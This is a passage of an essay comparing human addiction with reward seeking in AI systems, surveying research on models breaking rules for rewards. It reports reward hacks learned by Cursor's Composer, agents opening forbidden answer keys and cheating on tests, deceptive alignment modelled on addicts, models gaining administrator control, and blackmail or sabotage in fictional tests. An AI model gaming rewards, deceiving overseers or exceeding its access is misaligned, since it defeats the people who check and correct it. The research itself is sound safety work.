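A second test examined whether models would break a commitment for a reward. Researchers offered a model a euphoric image as a reward while it was handling an unsafe request, which models normally refuse. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that compliance was higher than with a neutral image, but usually by no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases by less than 5.

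This is a better measure of whether a model will compromise its values, because getting the reward requires it to break a rule it otherwise follows. The small effect is informative because the preference seemed so large. If one scale of value governed everything the model did, an image that it ranked above a cure for cancer should have bought many more unsafe answers. There are at least three possible explanations:

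- Refusing is worth even more to the model than the image.
- The model refuses by a trained rule, without comparing the refusal with the reward.
- The ranking mostly describes how the model answers questions about preferences, and has little influence on what it does.

According to the guide, Ren's team thought safety training might still take priority over the models' preferences, which fits either of the first two explanations. I suspect the third is also part of the answer. In contrived comparisons, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life, but no life depended on their answers.

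A small average effect can hide a larger one on borderline requests. Suppose a model firmly refuses 80 of 100 requests and the other 20 are borderline. If the promise of an image makes the model comply with 4 more of those 20, compliance rises by 4 percentage points overall but by 20 points among the borderline requests. Researchers could test for this by varying both how serious the request is and how many images are offered.

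Fortune reports that models that had already seen euphorics became more willing to comply when promised more. It is unclear how much of this increase was due to the promise, since seeing the images may have made the models more compliant in general. A control group should therefore see the same images without being promised more.

### Trading points for pleasure

Other researchers have tested whether models will give up a smaller goal to gain pleasure or avoid pain. In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues gave models a game whose stated aim was to score as many points as possible. In some versions, the option with the most points came with a stated amount of pain. In others, an option with fewer points came with a stated amount of pleasure.

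Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models each made at least one of the expected trade-offs. They mostly maximised points while the stated pain or pleasure was mild, but once it passed some level, they mostly gave up points to avoid the pain or get the pleasure. Two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, avoided pain however mild it was and tended to choose points over pleasure however intense it was. The first pattern suggests that pain or pleasure outweighed the points, while the second looks more like a fixed rule.

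These models only read a sentence about pain or pleasure. They could have learned from human writing that people give up points in a game to avoid agony. The experiment therefore shows that models can use such descriptions as reasons, but not that they have any state resembling pain. It also provides little evidence about serious commitments, since scoring points was only an instruction for one game.

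Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with the conversation topics they chose while moving around a virtual environment, sometimes with added costs and rewards. Statements and behaviour were reliably correlated, though more closely in some models than in others. But minor changes to the tests altered the models' responses, and Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether they measured welfare at all.

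A more direct method is to change a model's internal activity without telling it anything. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), Berg and Kaiser added a pattern associated with good or bad experiences to models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes while processing text. The models' later choices shifted in proportion to how much the researchers added, and the effect was robust in five of seven models. The models could not have been responding to a description of pleasure, because the text contained none.

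### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each in play money and a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30 per cent chance of paying out three times its value, so a $10 bet returned 0.3 × $30 = $9 on average, and the best strategy was to stop at once. Each game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt.

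Models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 per cent of games when every bet was fixed at $10, and in 5 to 72 per cent when they could bet any amount from $5 to $100. Larger bets can bankrupt a player faster, so the researchers also compared fixed and free bets with the same maximum. In the three models they tested this way, free betting still caused more bankruptcies at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average.

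To find out why, they gave one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, a little more freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The experimenters set every bet at $70 | 2% |
| The model chooses one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model chooses again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model chooses again each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

The model usually stopped at its first loss if its bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds if it could change the bet. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger lies in choosing a new bet after a loss, which is also when human gamblers chase their losses.

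The clearest evidence about commitments comes from a second task, in which models could either stop playing or make one of three losing investments. Asking models to set their own profit goal roughly doubled bankruptcies, from about 19 to 36 per cent of games. Models also raised their goals during play in 25 to 37 per cent of games, counting only goals they stated outright.

A goal of this kind is like a gambler's resolution to go home once he is $50 ahead. A model that reaches its goal and then sets a higher one has abandoned its own stopping rule. But the model had been prompted to set the goal only moments earlier, and abandoning it broke no promise to anyone. The models may also have interpreted a request to set goals as encouragement to be ambitious. So I would call this poor self-regulation rather than a betrayal of values.

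The six models also date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies in every model that had shown them. Some of the gambling may therefore have come from failing to apply simple arithmetic, a mistake stronger models might not make.

### Inside the gambling models

Lee and colleagues examined the internal activity of two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, just before each bet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From these features they could partly predict how riskily the model would bet, even after removing the effects of its balance and the number of rounds played.

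The researchers did not find a general "gambling feature", because the pattern that predicted a given kind of risk differed from game to game. Changing activity along the directions that best predicted risk also didn't change the bets. A cruder method changed how much both models wagered, more clearly in Gemma. The researchers subtracted the model's average activity before low bets from its average before high bets, and added the difference back in. Something in that difference therefore affects the size of a bet, but it could be anything from optimism to a preference for writing larger numbers.

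The models may just have been imitating gamblers. When Lee and colleagues added an example game to the prompt in which a player kept raising the bets, bankruptcies increased in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, so the models were not simply copying the player in the prompt. But this test can't rule out imitation learned in training, from the many stories, forum posts and case histories in which gamblers chase their losses.

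The method in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) could be adapted to this question. The paper gives models the abstract of a research article on how people respond to losses, or no abstract, and then asks whether they would accept various bets. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one of them on text without stories about gamblers, and let both play the slot machine.

### Rule-breaking after repeated rejection

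People also take drugs to escape distress, and a model might break rules more readily when its work is going badly than when someone offers it something it prefers. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) rejected the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B up to seven times in a row, regardless of what it wrote. They then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle.

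After seven rejections the model misbehaved 65 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often. Internal signs of frustration and desperation, which the researchers had learned to detect in unrelated text, helped predict misbehaviour. A rise of one standard deviation in either corresponded to an increase in the chance of misbehaviour from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent.

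The rejections also taught the model that honest answers would fail, so frustration is not the only explanation. An agent that calmly compared its options would then have more reason to open the answer key. The neutral replies don't control for this because they didn't give the model that information. When Jhaveri and colleagues directly increased the internal signs of desperation, without any rejections, misbehaviour didn't rise. They note that the increase was small, so this is weak evidence that desperation was not the cause.

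Stronger interventions on other models have had large effects. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an experiment by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in which adding a "pain" pattern to models' internal activity raised the share of choices that harmed the user from 0–4 per cent to 25–75 per cent. The harmful option offered the models no reward to outweigh their commitment to avoid harm, so the intervention seems more likely to have bypassed that commitment. An equally strong "fear" pattern had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the intervention merely disrupted the model's thinking. But prompts that raised the same "pain" pattern never led the model to choose harm.

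### What would count as functional pleasure?

Ren's team say they measured "functional pleasure and pain", meaning states that affect behaviour as pleasure and pain do, whether or not the model feels anything. Williams accepts that researchers have found internal states that vary systematically and affect what models write, but he doesn't accept that they have shown that these states work like pleasure. The states could instead be preferences, beliefs about what is valuable, or part of a role the model is playing. The question "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" presupposes that the model can be happy, and so may prompt it to play a character who can.

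Williams would want evidence that such a state does several things that pleasure and displeasure do in people and animals.

- It should make the model seek more of what is good and less of what is bad, and act to change the state itself, as someone with a headache takes a painkiller.
- It should help the model compare very different options, and learn from their results.
- It should belong to the model. Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same internal patterns for its own apparent emotions and for those of users and fictional characters.
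- It should colour the model's judgement, as a bad mood makes people interpret an ambiguous remark as an insult.

Jhaveri and colleagues set a different standard because they want to predict bad behaviour. They ask whether several measures of a state change together, whether the state predicts behaviour outside the situation that produced it, and whether training meant to change the state changes more than the model's tone. Their results only partly pass the first two tests. They pass the third, because retrained models broke fewer rules than the original even when they all continued exactly the same conversation. But most of the retrained models also broke fewer rules after neutral replies, so the training had mainly improved their behaviour in general.

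*Position* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), whose full title calls AI welfare "bullshit", takes a more hostile view. According to Jhaveri and colleagues' summary, it argues that developers shape both the model and the signs they use to judge its welfare, so ordinary training can create or remove those signs. It adds that nothing else would reveal a mistaken measure of welfare, whereas a model that lacks some ability eventually fails at real work. An earlier experiment on Gemma offers some support for this argument, since a small amount of training removed the model's expressions of frustration.

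Jhaveri and colleagues reply that a measure used for safety can fail visibly. If a frustration score doesn't predict which models open the answer key, it is useless. I think this answers Xiao and colleagues on safety but doesn't answer Williams. A simple count of rejections, which nobody would call a feeling, would also predict which models open the answer key.

### A test for "wanting" without "liking"

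None of these experiments separates "wanting" from "liking", as Berridge and Robinson's did in rats. The four-option test measured pursuit, a sign of "wanting", but the signs of "liking" rose with it: the euphoric images also raised models' self-ratings from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made their writing more cheerful. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) recorded GPT models' bets and their self-reported happiness. But both were typed answers, and a model can infer a plausible happiness rating from the size of a win.

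Williams proposes a "painkiller test", in which a model can press one of three buttons. One raises an internal state that researchers suspect is pleasure, one lowers it, and one does nothing. The researchers don't tell the model which is which, and they see which button it keeps pressing. The test is close to what Olds and Milner did with rats, and would leave the same doubt about whether the pressing had anything to do with pleasure.

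A better experiment would need separate measures of pursuit and reaction, and a way to change one of them.

1. To measure "wanting", researchers could find out how many points a model will give up to see a certain image.
2. To measure "liking", they could show it the image without giving it a choice, as Berridge's rats received sugar through a tube, and then have it complete ambiguous sentences. Williams suggests such sentences as a test of mood. The researchers would first have to show that the completions become more positive after events that should please the model, such as solving a hard problem.
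3. They could then alter the model's internal activity only while it was choosing. Oscar Gilg and colleagues have already found a pattern in Gemma 3 27B that makes it choose tasks it would otherwise reject, although the method failed in a larger Qwen model.

Suppose the model gives up 5 points for the image at first and 20 when its activity is altered, but its reaction to getting the image stays the same. That would be evidence of "wanting" without "liking", provided an equally strong random change had no such effect. If its reaction also grew, the experiment would not have separated the two.

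The researchers could then replace the points with a rule, so that the model could see the image only by opening a forbidden file. They would ask the unaltered model whether the image was worth breaking the rule for. If it answered no and left the file closed, but opened the file when they altered its activity, it would resemble the man who goes into his old bar for a drink he values less than his promise.

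## Where does the comparison with addiction fail?

The man outside his old bar has a body, a family he loved before he drank, and a brain that changes a little with every drink. A language model that opens a forbidden file may have nothing comparable to any of these. Each difference rules out some conclusions about AI systems that would be reasonable about people, though several are smaller differences than they look.

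### A drug changes the brain that takes it

Redish's model and incentive sensitization both describe a brain that changes with repeated doses. Most deployed language models don't change in this way, because engineers fix their weights, the numbers that determine how they respond, before release. A user's praise doesn't strengthen whatever produced the answer, and nothing else the model receives in use acts as a training reward either. We therefore can't infer from these theories that such a model will pursue high scores or euphoric images more strongly the more of them it gets.

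Some companies keep training a model after release. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Composer learned two reward hacks from this live training:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to send broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward.
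- Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. Attempting a task with a 20 per cent chance of success then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so a broken request, which scores 0, is the better choice. The same is true of any task with less than a 50 per cent chance of success. Cursor removed this incentive by counting broken requests as failures.

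The argument from fixed weights gives little reassurance about a system like Composer. Each version stays the same while people use it, but the version released a few hours later has learned from what they did.

### What context and stored memory change

A model with fixed weights can still respond to its context, the text it is processing. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models their earlier answers with a numerical score for each, and the answers improved as the context grew. They call this reinforcement learning during use. If they are right, a long session could do some of what training does.

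In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026), Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested whether the scores caused the improvement. They gave a model its earlier attempts at coding and science tasks with true scores, random scores or no scores, and it improved about equally in all three cases. Even when they reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts appeared best, the model did much better than without any earlier attempts. In a further test with six models, true scores both helped and outperformed random and reversed scores in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem.

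Showing models their earlier attempts mattered more than showing them the scores. When the researchers showed one model its earlier attempts without scores, the share of its new answers that matched an earlier one rose from 16 to 34 per cent. This supports the suggestion that the models Roth and colleagues called "addicted" to a hack were partly copying their own recent behaviour. Copying at this rate can't fully explain why those models almost always repeated the hack, but they also had evidence that it worked. Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-sized models, so stronger ones may make more use of scores.

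Stored memory lets such effects outlast a session. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents correctly update outdated software tests and keep notes on their work. They then gave the agents new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the agents could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated 74 per cent of the time with its notes, compared with 29 per cent without them. The notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

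The agents in that experiment had earned nothing by cheating, so their notes are a poor parallel to a drug. They had turned a procedure that was right for one job into a general rule. An experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is a closer parallel, because the agents' memories recorded which actions had earned good feedback. Leading models of 2025 often repeated those actions when doing so no longer served the user. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot.

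Shao and colleagues also let a coding agent collect strategies from ordinary programming work, and its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. The agent's weights had not changed, so memory alone can weaken a commitment. But an engineer can delete the stored strategies, and the model will then behave as it did before. The long risk of relapse after detoxification therefore tells us little about a model whose memory has been cleared, because a person's history with heroin can't be deleted.

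### Need, tolerance and withdrawal

Language models have no known counterpart of hunger, tolerance or withdrawal, so the opponent-process theory of withdrawal does not apply to them directly. This also removes the usual reason to expect an agent to need ever larger rewards.

Engineers can build needs into an artificial agent, as Metoyer did in the grid world with a reward button. In some of those experiments, each need grew by 1/160 per step, so it took 80 steps to climb from zero to its starting level of 0.5. Pressing the button didn't change that rate, so the agent had needs but no tolerance or withdrawal. If each press had instead made the needs grow 10 per cent faster, then after ten presses a need would return to 0.5 in about 31 steps, and the agent would depend on the button more the more it used it.

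Some training methods compare each reward with a running average, so a constant reward gradually stops strengthening behaviour. This resembles tolerance, but the adjustment is part of the training process and isn't present in a released model.

Language models do show signs of something like distress. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic describes emotion-related patterns of internal activity. When the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved, the pattern associated with desperation rose as its attempts failed, then fell when it settled for a trivial case. In some other tasks, this kind of activity rose before the model hacked its reward.

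The model's bad state eased when it took a shortcut, which matches part of the withdrawal theory. But that state came from failing at a task, not from losing a reward the model was used to. To look for withdrawal, researchers could show a model euphoric images throughout a long session and then stop. The parallel would be much closer if the model became more willing to break rules for an image than a model that had never seen one, and if the effect grew with the number of images it had seen.

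### When commitment and temptation have the same source

A father who becomes addicted to a drug loved his daughter before he first took it, and he still needs food, sleep and company. These older drives give him reasons to resist and something to return to. The soldiers who gave up heroin after Vietnam came home to families and jobs. By contrast, an AI system's honesty and its pull toward high scores may both come from training, so we can't assume that older, better values will regain control when the temptation goes away.

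An addict's other values come before the addiction, but a model can develop the two in the reverse order. In OpenAI's o3, the tendency to please graders grew during capability training, before any safety training, so any commitment to honesty that safety training gave the model came later.

Motives that come from the same source can still conflict. A child can learn both honesty and eagerness to please from the same parents' approval, and later find that being honest can mean displeasing people. An earlier commitment can also survive later training. Che and Wu's models, for example, became safe again once the payoff dashboard was hidden.

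Training also produces preferences that nobody intended. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to choose between changes the model had suggested for its own welfare and small benefits to other people. The model chose the welfare changes 83 per cent of the time when the alternative was saving a user a few hours, but only 12 per cent of the time when the alternative was sparing someone a minor harm, such as an insult. Anthropic had trained the model to avoid harm but had not directly trained its preferences about welfare.

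These were choices between descriptions, and the 83 per cent fell to 59 when the question didn't mention Anthropic's welfare team. Still, the results suggest that a trained commitment can outrank a preference that arose on its own, so it would be wrong to assume that every trained value hides a stronger desire.

### An intrusion or a loophole?

In Redish's model, a drug corrupts the learning signal, but most reward hacking leaves that signal intact. The program in the boat race earns exactly the points its designers assigned to bonus items, so his theory can't explain why it circles.

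Africa and Ting argue that the remedy for ordinary reward hacking is a better definition of what to reward, while the remedy for wireheading is to build systems in which agents can't gain control of their reward signals. In the boat race, for example, protecting the scoring program from tampering wouldn't stop the boat from circling.

A slot machine puts no drug into the brain and pays out as its makers intended, yet people become addicted to it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise attributes reward hacking to capable models optimising an imperfect measure, rather than to a particular flaw in their training. Gambling is therefore a better comparison than heroin for most reward hacking. But the comparison is between situations, and the mechanisms that keep a gambler playing may have no counterpart in a model.

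### Addicts as a model of deceptive agents

On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare people with addictions to deceptively aligned agents. Like Carlsmith's schemer, such an agent behaves well in training to protect goals it expects to pursue later.

Mir-Montazeri, who has worked as a doctor on a psychiatric ward, describes a composite patient called Dave. Dave repeatedly comes home in tears and asks to sleep on the couch. His family believes he has changed, and a few days later he disappears with their money and valuables.

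Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner explain Dave's deception by what he needs from other people. He wants drugs, and to get them he needs shelter, money or a prescription from people who want him to stop. They will help only if they think he shares their aim, so he has a reason to pretend he does. An AI system whose goals differed from its developers' could have the same reason to deceive them. Doctors learn to watch what such patients do rather than rely on what they say.

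They also see in addicts some of the subgoals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects of agents with almost any final goal. Addicts acquire resources, for example, and drug culture helps keep their goal in place, even if they don't intend it to. But they don't generally try to make themselves more intelligent, another subgoal on Bostrom's list.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner point out several ways in which the comparison fails:

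- Addicts' thinking tends to decline as the addiction progresses, which limits the harm they can do. An AI system has no such limit by default.
- Addicts don't seem to face an immediate threat of having their goals modified, so deceptive alignment in the technical sense doesn't fit them.
- Addicts are human, which makes them easy for us to understand. An AI system may misunderstand us, or we may misunderstand it, in ways that no addict would prepare us for.

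I think the comparison fails less completely on the second point than they suggest. A patient who says the right things until the clinic discharges him is avoiding further treatment, and he expects the pressure to end. I think their picture of addicts as nearly single-minded is a more serious weakness. It fits neither the crack users who took Carl Hart's $20 nor the many people in Heyman's survey who recovered. Dave is a good example of deception for a reward but not a typical addict.

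A reward-seeking AI system might not show the decline that can expose an addiction. A heroin user who misses work loses the money that pays for heroin, and his family eventually notices. The AI system could get high scores, and its developers might respond by giving it more work and more access, which would give it more opportunities to seek reward. A competent system could also hide its aim by behaving well wherever it expected someone to check.

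Human addiction doesn't always impair planning. Many smokers hold demanding jobs for decades. Artificial agents drawn to reward aren't always competent, and Metoyer's agents with a reward button almost never learned their task. Whether a reward-seeking system stays competent depends on whether the behaviour that earns reward also exercises useful skills, as passing difficult tests often does and pressing a button does not.

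### Would an AI system wish to stop?

Many people with addictions want to be rid of the desire they act on. An agent that breaks rules for reward may not want this. If so, it is less like Frankfurt's unwilling addict than his wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. We therefore can't infer from the agent's rule-breaking that it would welcome correction.

The closest thing to an inner conflict in a language model may be what Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model calculated that the area of a triangle was 24, but wrote 48. It flagged the mistake and tried to correct it, but wrote 48 again. It then wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later attributed the error to a demon before giving 48 as its final answer.

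The training data wrongly listed 48 as the correct answer, so earlier training had rewarded the model for giving it. Anthropic's researchers traced the answer to an internal feature that promoted "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. The problem had become a cue for a rewarded response, which bypassed the model's own calculation. The model's behavior resembles that of the man who lit a cigarette while praising apples as a way to avoid smoking.

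But this looks more like a slip than a craving, because nothing suggests that the model expected or wanted a reward for writing 48. Anthropic later found the same behaviour in about 0.01 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts, including some where no answer had been wrongly marked. The model sometimes got stuck on a variable name in a program, which suggests that memorised text can cause thrashing without a mistaken reward.

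Models also say that they want to change their own habits, as unwilling addicts do. Anthropic reports that when Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, interviewed early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, the model consistently wished it hedged less. But Eleos also found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which tasks it chose, so its statements are limited evidence of what it would do about its hedging.

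Researchers could base a behavioural test on the experiment in which pigeons pecked a key to prevent their own later choice. Before a coding task, researchers could let a model give up some points to have the answer key locked away. If the model often gave up points for the lock, and often opened the answer key when no lock was offered, that would suggest a conflict between what it preferred beforehand and what it did once it had access to the file.

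A model might also buy the lock just to impress its grader. To rule this out, researchers could give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether both still bought the lock.

### The same mathematics in different machinery

The biological differences may matter less than they seem to, because brains and programs can learn by the same equations. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) offer some support for this view in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a small network to predict, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model would answer a problem correctly. The network could do this using less than 1 per cent of the model's neurons, which they call value neurons.

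They then switched off the top 1 per cent of these neurons in one layer of a Qwen model. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75 to 37 per cent, but its recall of facts hardly changed. Switching off the same number of random neurons did no harm.

Other neurons tracked the prediction error. If a step in the model's reasoning raises its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, the error is about 0.5. Activity in these neurons tended to peak at such steps and dip at mistakes. Xu and colleagues call them dopamine neurons. They say their evidence that the value neurons have any causal effect is preliminary.

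Even if the findings hold up, these neurons differ from Schultz's. A monkey's prediction error changes what it expects on the next trial, whereas a similar signal in a released model might affect the rest of the answer but doesn't change the weights. The neurons also track the chance of being right, and being right need not be one of the model's goals.

I think the mathematical reply is correct for systems in training but much weaker for systems in use. The runaway estimate in Redish's model would climb in a program just as it would in a rat, but only if the program learned from a signal like the one in the model. Each theory of addiction applies only under its own conditions of this kind.

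| Theory | What the agent must have | Do current AI systems have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Foresight about how a choice will change its later preferences, and one scale on which to compare the results | In part. Language models can reason about being retrained, but it is unclear whether a single scale governs their choices. |
| Hyperbolic discounting | A preference that reverses as the smaller reward gets close | Standard reinforcement-learning agents don't. Agents that combine several time horizons can. In language models, the evidence comes from questions about imagined delays. |
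| Incentive sensitization | A pull toward cues that can grow without a matching growth in the reaction to the reward | Not shown. No experiment has yet separated the two in a language model. |
| Opponent process (withdrawal) | A bad state that past rewards make worse and another reward relieves | Not known in language models. Designers could build it into an agent. |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | A mode in which a cue determines the action regardless of its consequences | Cues can switch trained behaviour on and off. Disregard for consequences is not established, though answer thrashing comes close. |
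| Costly temptation | A loss from resisting an option, even when the agent doesn't take it | Not shown. Standard reinforcement-learning agents lose nothing by rejecting an option. |
| Distorted prediction error | Learning from a signal that stays positive however well the agent predicts the reward | Not in ordinary training, though a bug could create it. A model with fixed weights can't learn from such a signal in use. |
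| Habit | A response that continues after its result has lost its value | Sometimes. A released model can keep giving a response that training rewarded by mistake. |
| Melioration | Choices that compare only immediate results, although each choice affects later ones | Possible in agents that discount steeply or have no record of their recent choices. |

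## Which treatments for addiction suggest safeguards for learned agents?

A safeguard can work even on an agent that has nothing like an addiction. A lock keeps an answer key from a program that has no cravings, just as it keeps whisky from a man who craves it. Engineers could have thought of most such safeguards without knowing about addiction, so the comparison is useful mainly where experience with people helps predict when a safeguard will fail.

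### Limits set in advance

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "self-command" for the ways people restrain their own later behaviour. One of his examples was a cocaine clinic in Denver where patients wrote self-incriminating letters, which the clinic would send if a patient failed a drug test. A doctor's letter, for instance, might confess his drug use to the state medical board.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a milder contract in the Philippines. A bank offered 781 smokers an account that they could pay into for six months but not withdraw from. Those who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the rest lost it to charity. Only 83 of them (11 per cent) signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly the cost of six months' cigarettes.

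The researchers tested people again after a year, with little warning and no deposits at stake. Roughly 9 to 15 per cent of the control group passed, and smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. The ranges come mostly from different ways of counting people the researchers couldn't test.

That is a large effect for a cheap treatment, but most people who signed up didn't quit. Of the 83 who signed, 54 failed the six-month test and only 21 passed after a year. Even the lowest estimate implies about 27 extra quitters among the 781 people offered the contract, more than the 21 contract holders who passed. Either the offer also led some people to quit without signing, which Giné and colleagues consider possible, or the estimate is somewhat too high.

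Two-thirds of the smokers who signed the contract already tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke, compared with half of those who declined. The signers look like sophisticated agents, who foresee their own lapses. A naive smoker may need the contract just as much but sees no reason to sign it. An AI agent that wrongly expected to behave well might turn down an optional limit for the same reason, so designers should impose the limit themselves. For example, they could remove a coding agent's access to the answer key before a task begins and give it no way to restore that access.

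Such a limit prevents the agent from taking the forbidden action, so it works whether the reward would outweigh the agent's commitment or an impulse would bypass it. But it doesn't affect what the agent would do without it. One woman in the trial got her deposit back and stayed off cigarettes for a year, then relapsed. She worked in a bar where people kept offering her cigarettes, and the fear of losing her savings had helped her refuse. A capable agent may also find a way around its limits, as OpenAI's models did when they gained administrator control of an internal system.

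Engineers already restrict agents' permissions for ordinary security reasons, and the smoking trial adds little to the case for doing so. It does suggest testing how an agent behaves after a restriction ends before trusting it without one.

### Treating many choices as one

George Ainslie argued that people can also restrain themselves with personal rules, which work by bundling many choices into one. A drinker who might choose to drink when he considers only tonight may choose not to when he considers whether to drink every night.

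Hyperbolic discounting can explain the difference. With k = 1 per day, an agent prefers 50 now to 100 in three days, because the 100 is worth only 25 to it now. Suppose the agent faces the same choice every day for 30 days and treats all 30 as a single choice. The present values of always taking the 50 add up to about 200, and those of always waiting add up to about 226. The agent therefore has reason to resolve to wait every time, including today. Bundling the choices this way would not change an exponential discounter's preference, because it ranks the two rewards the same way however far away they are.

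The rule works only if the agent believes that today's choice affects its later ones. In this example, the agent loses 25 by waiting today and gains about 51 by keeping the rule on the other 29 days. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of keeping the rule later by at least about 50 percentage points. After one lapse the agent may stop believing that waiting has this effect, and then it has no reason to wait today either. A drinker also has a reason to look for exceptions, such as a wedding, that let him drink without seeming to break his rule.

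The nearest counterpart for a language model is training it on general principles instead of separate forbidden acts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at Anthropic. In the tests, which used fictional scenarios, a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time.

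- Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.
- When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much text.
- Training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice worked equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

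The quality of the advice mattered. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

The model trained on advice also did better than the others in a broader audit. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the test. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Even a general commitment can have exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, a little like a person who has quit drinking but makes an exception for weddings.

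Training on principles may make a commitment harder to outweigh or bypass, but it may not stop later training from changing it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their training lasted through further reinforcement learning, though this later stage rewarded harmless behaviour. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encouraged it.

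Researchers have also reached different conclusions about how far such training carries over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer behavioural audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But Anthropic acknowledges that the study did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

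I don't think Ainslie's theory explains any of these results. In his theory, a drinker keeps a rule because he expects tonight's choice to affect his later ones, and nothing suggests that Claude refuses to blackmail someone for that reason. Ainslie's warning about lapses is more relevant, because a model that learns one kind of cheating in training sometimes then misbehaves in other ways.

### Permission to cheat

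The psychologist Alan Marlatt noticed that people who break a resolution to abstain often blame their weakness and then give up. His treatment for preventing relapse teaches them to see a lapse as a mistake in a difficult situation. The AI counterpart is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that it is supposed to show some unwanted behaviour. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, telling a model that cheating on coding tasks was acceptable made the cheating lead to much less misbehaviour of other kinds.

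Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method with a harmless habit in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When tested without the instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals.

Researchers trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking, and on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each kind of training made the models misbehave in ways they weren't trained to. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, although the models still learned the behaviour they were trained on.

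Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Wichers and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), offer a simple mathematical model of this. Suppose a model flatters users in 10 per cent of its answers, and training will raise that to 90 per cent. Training has to add 80 percentage points without an instruction, but only 20 if an instruction to flatter already raises the rate to 70 per cent. If all 20 points remain when developers remove the instruction, the model will flatter users in 30 per cent of its answers instead of 90.

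In this model, instructions that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training should work better, and developers can easily check how strongly they do so. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to bring out harmful behaviour often fail to, perhaps because the models refuse. The best of ten rewordings told the model to act as a "villainous and wicked advisor" and brought out more of the behaviour.

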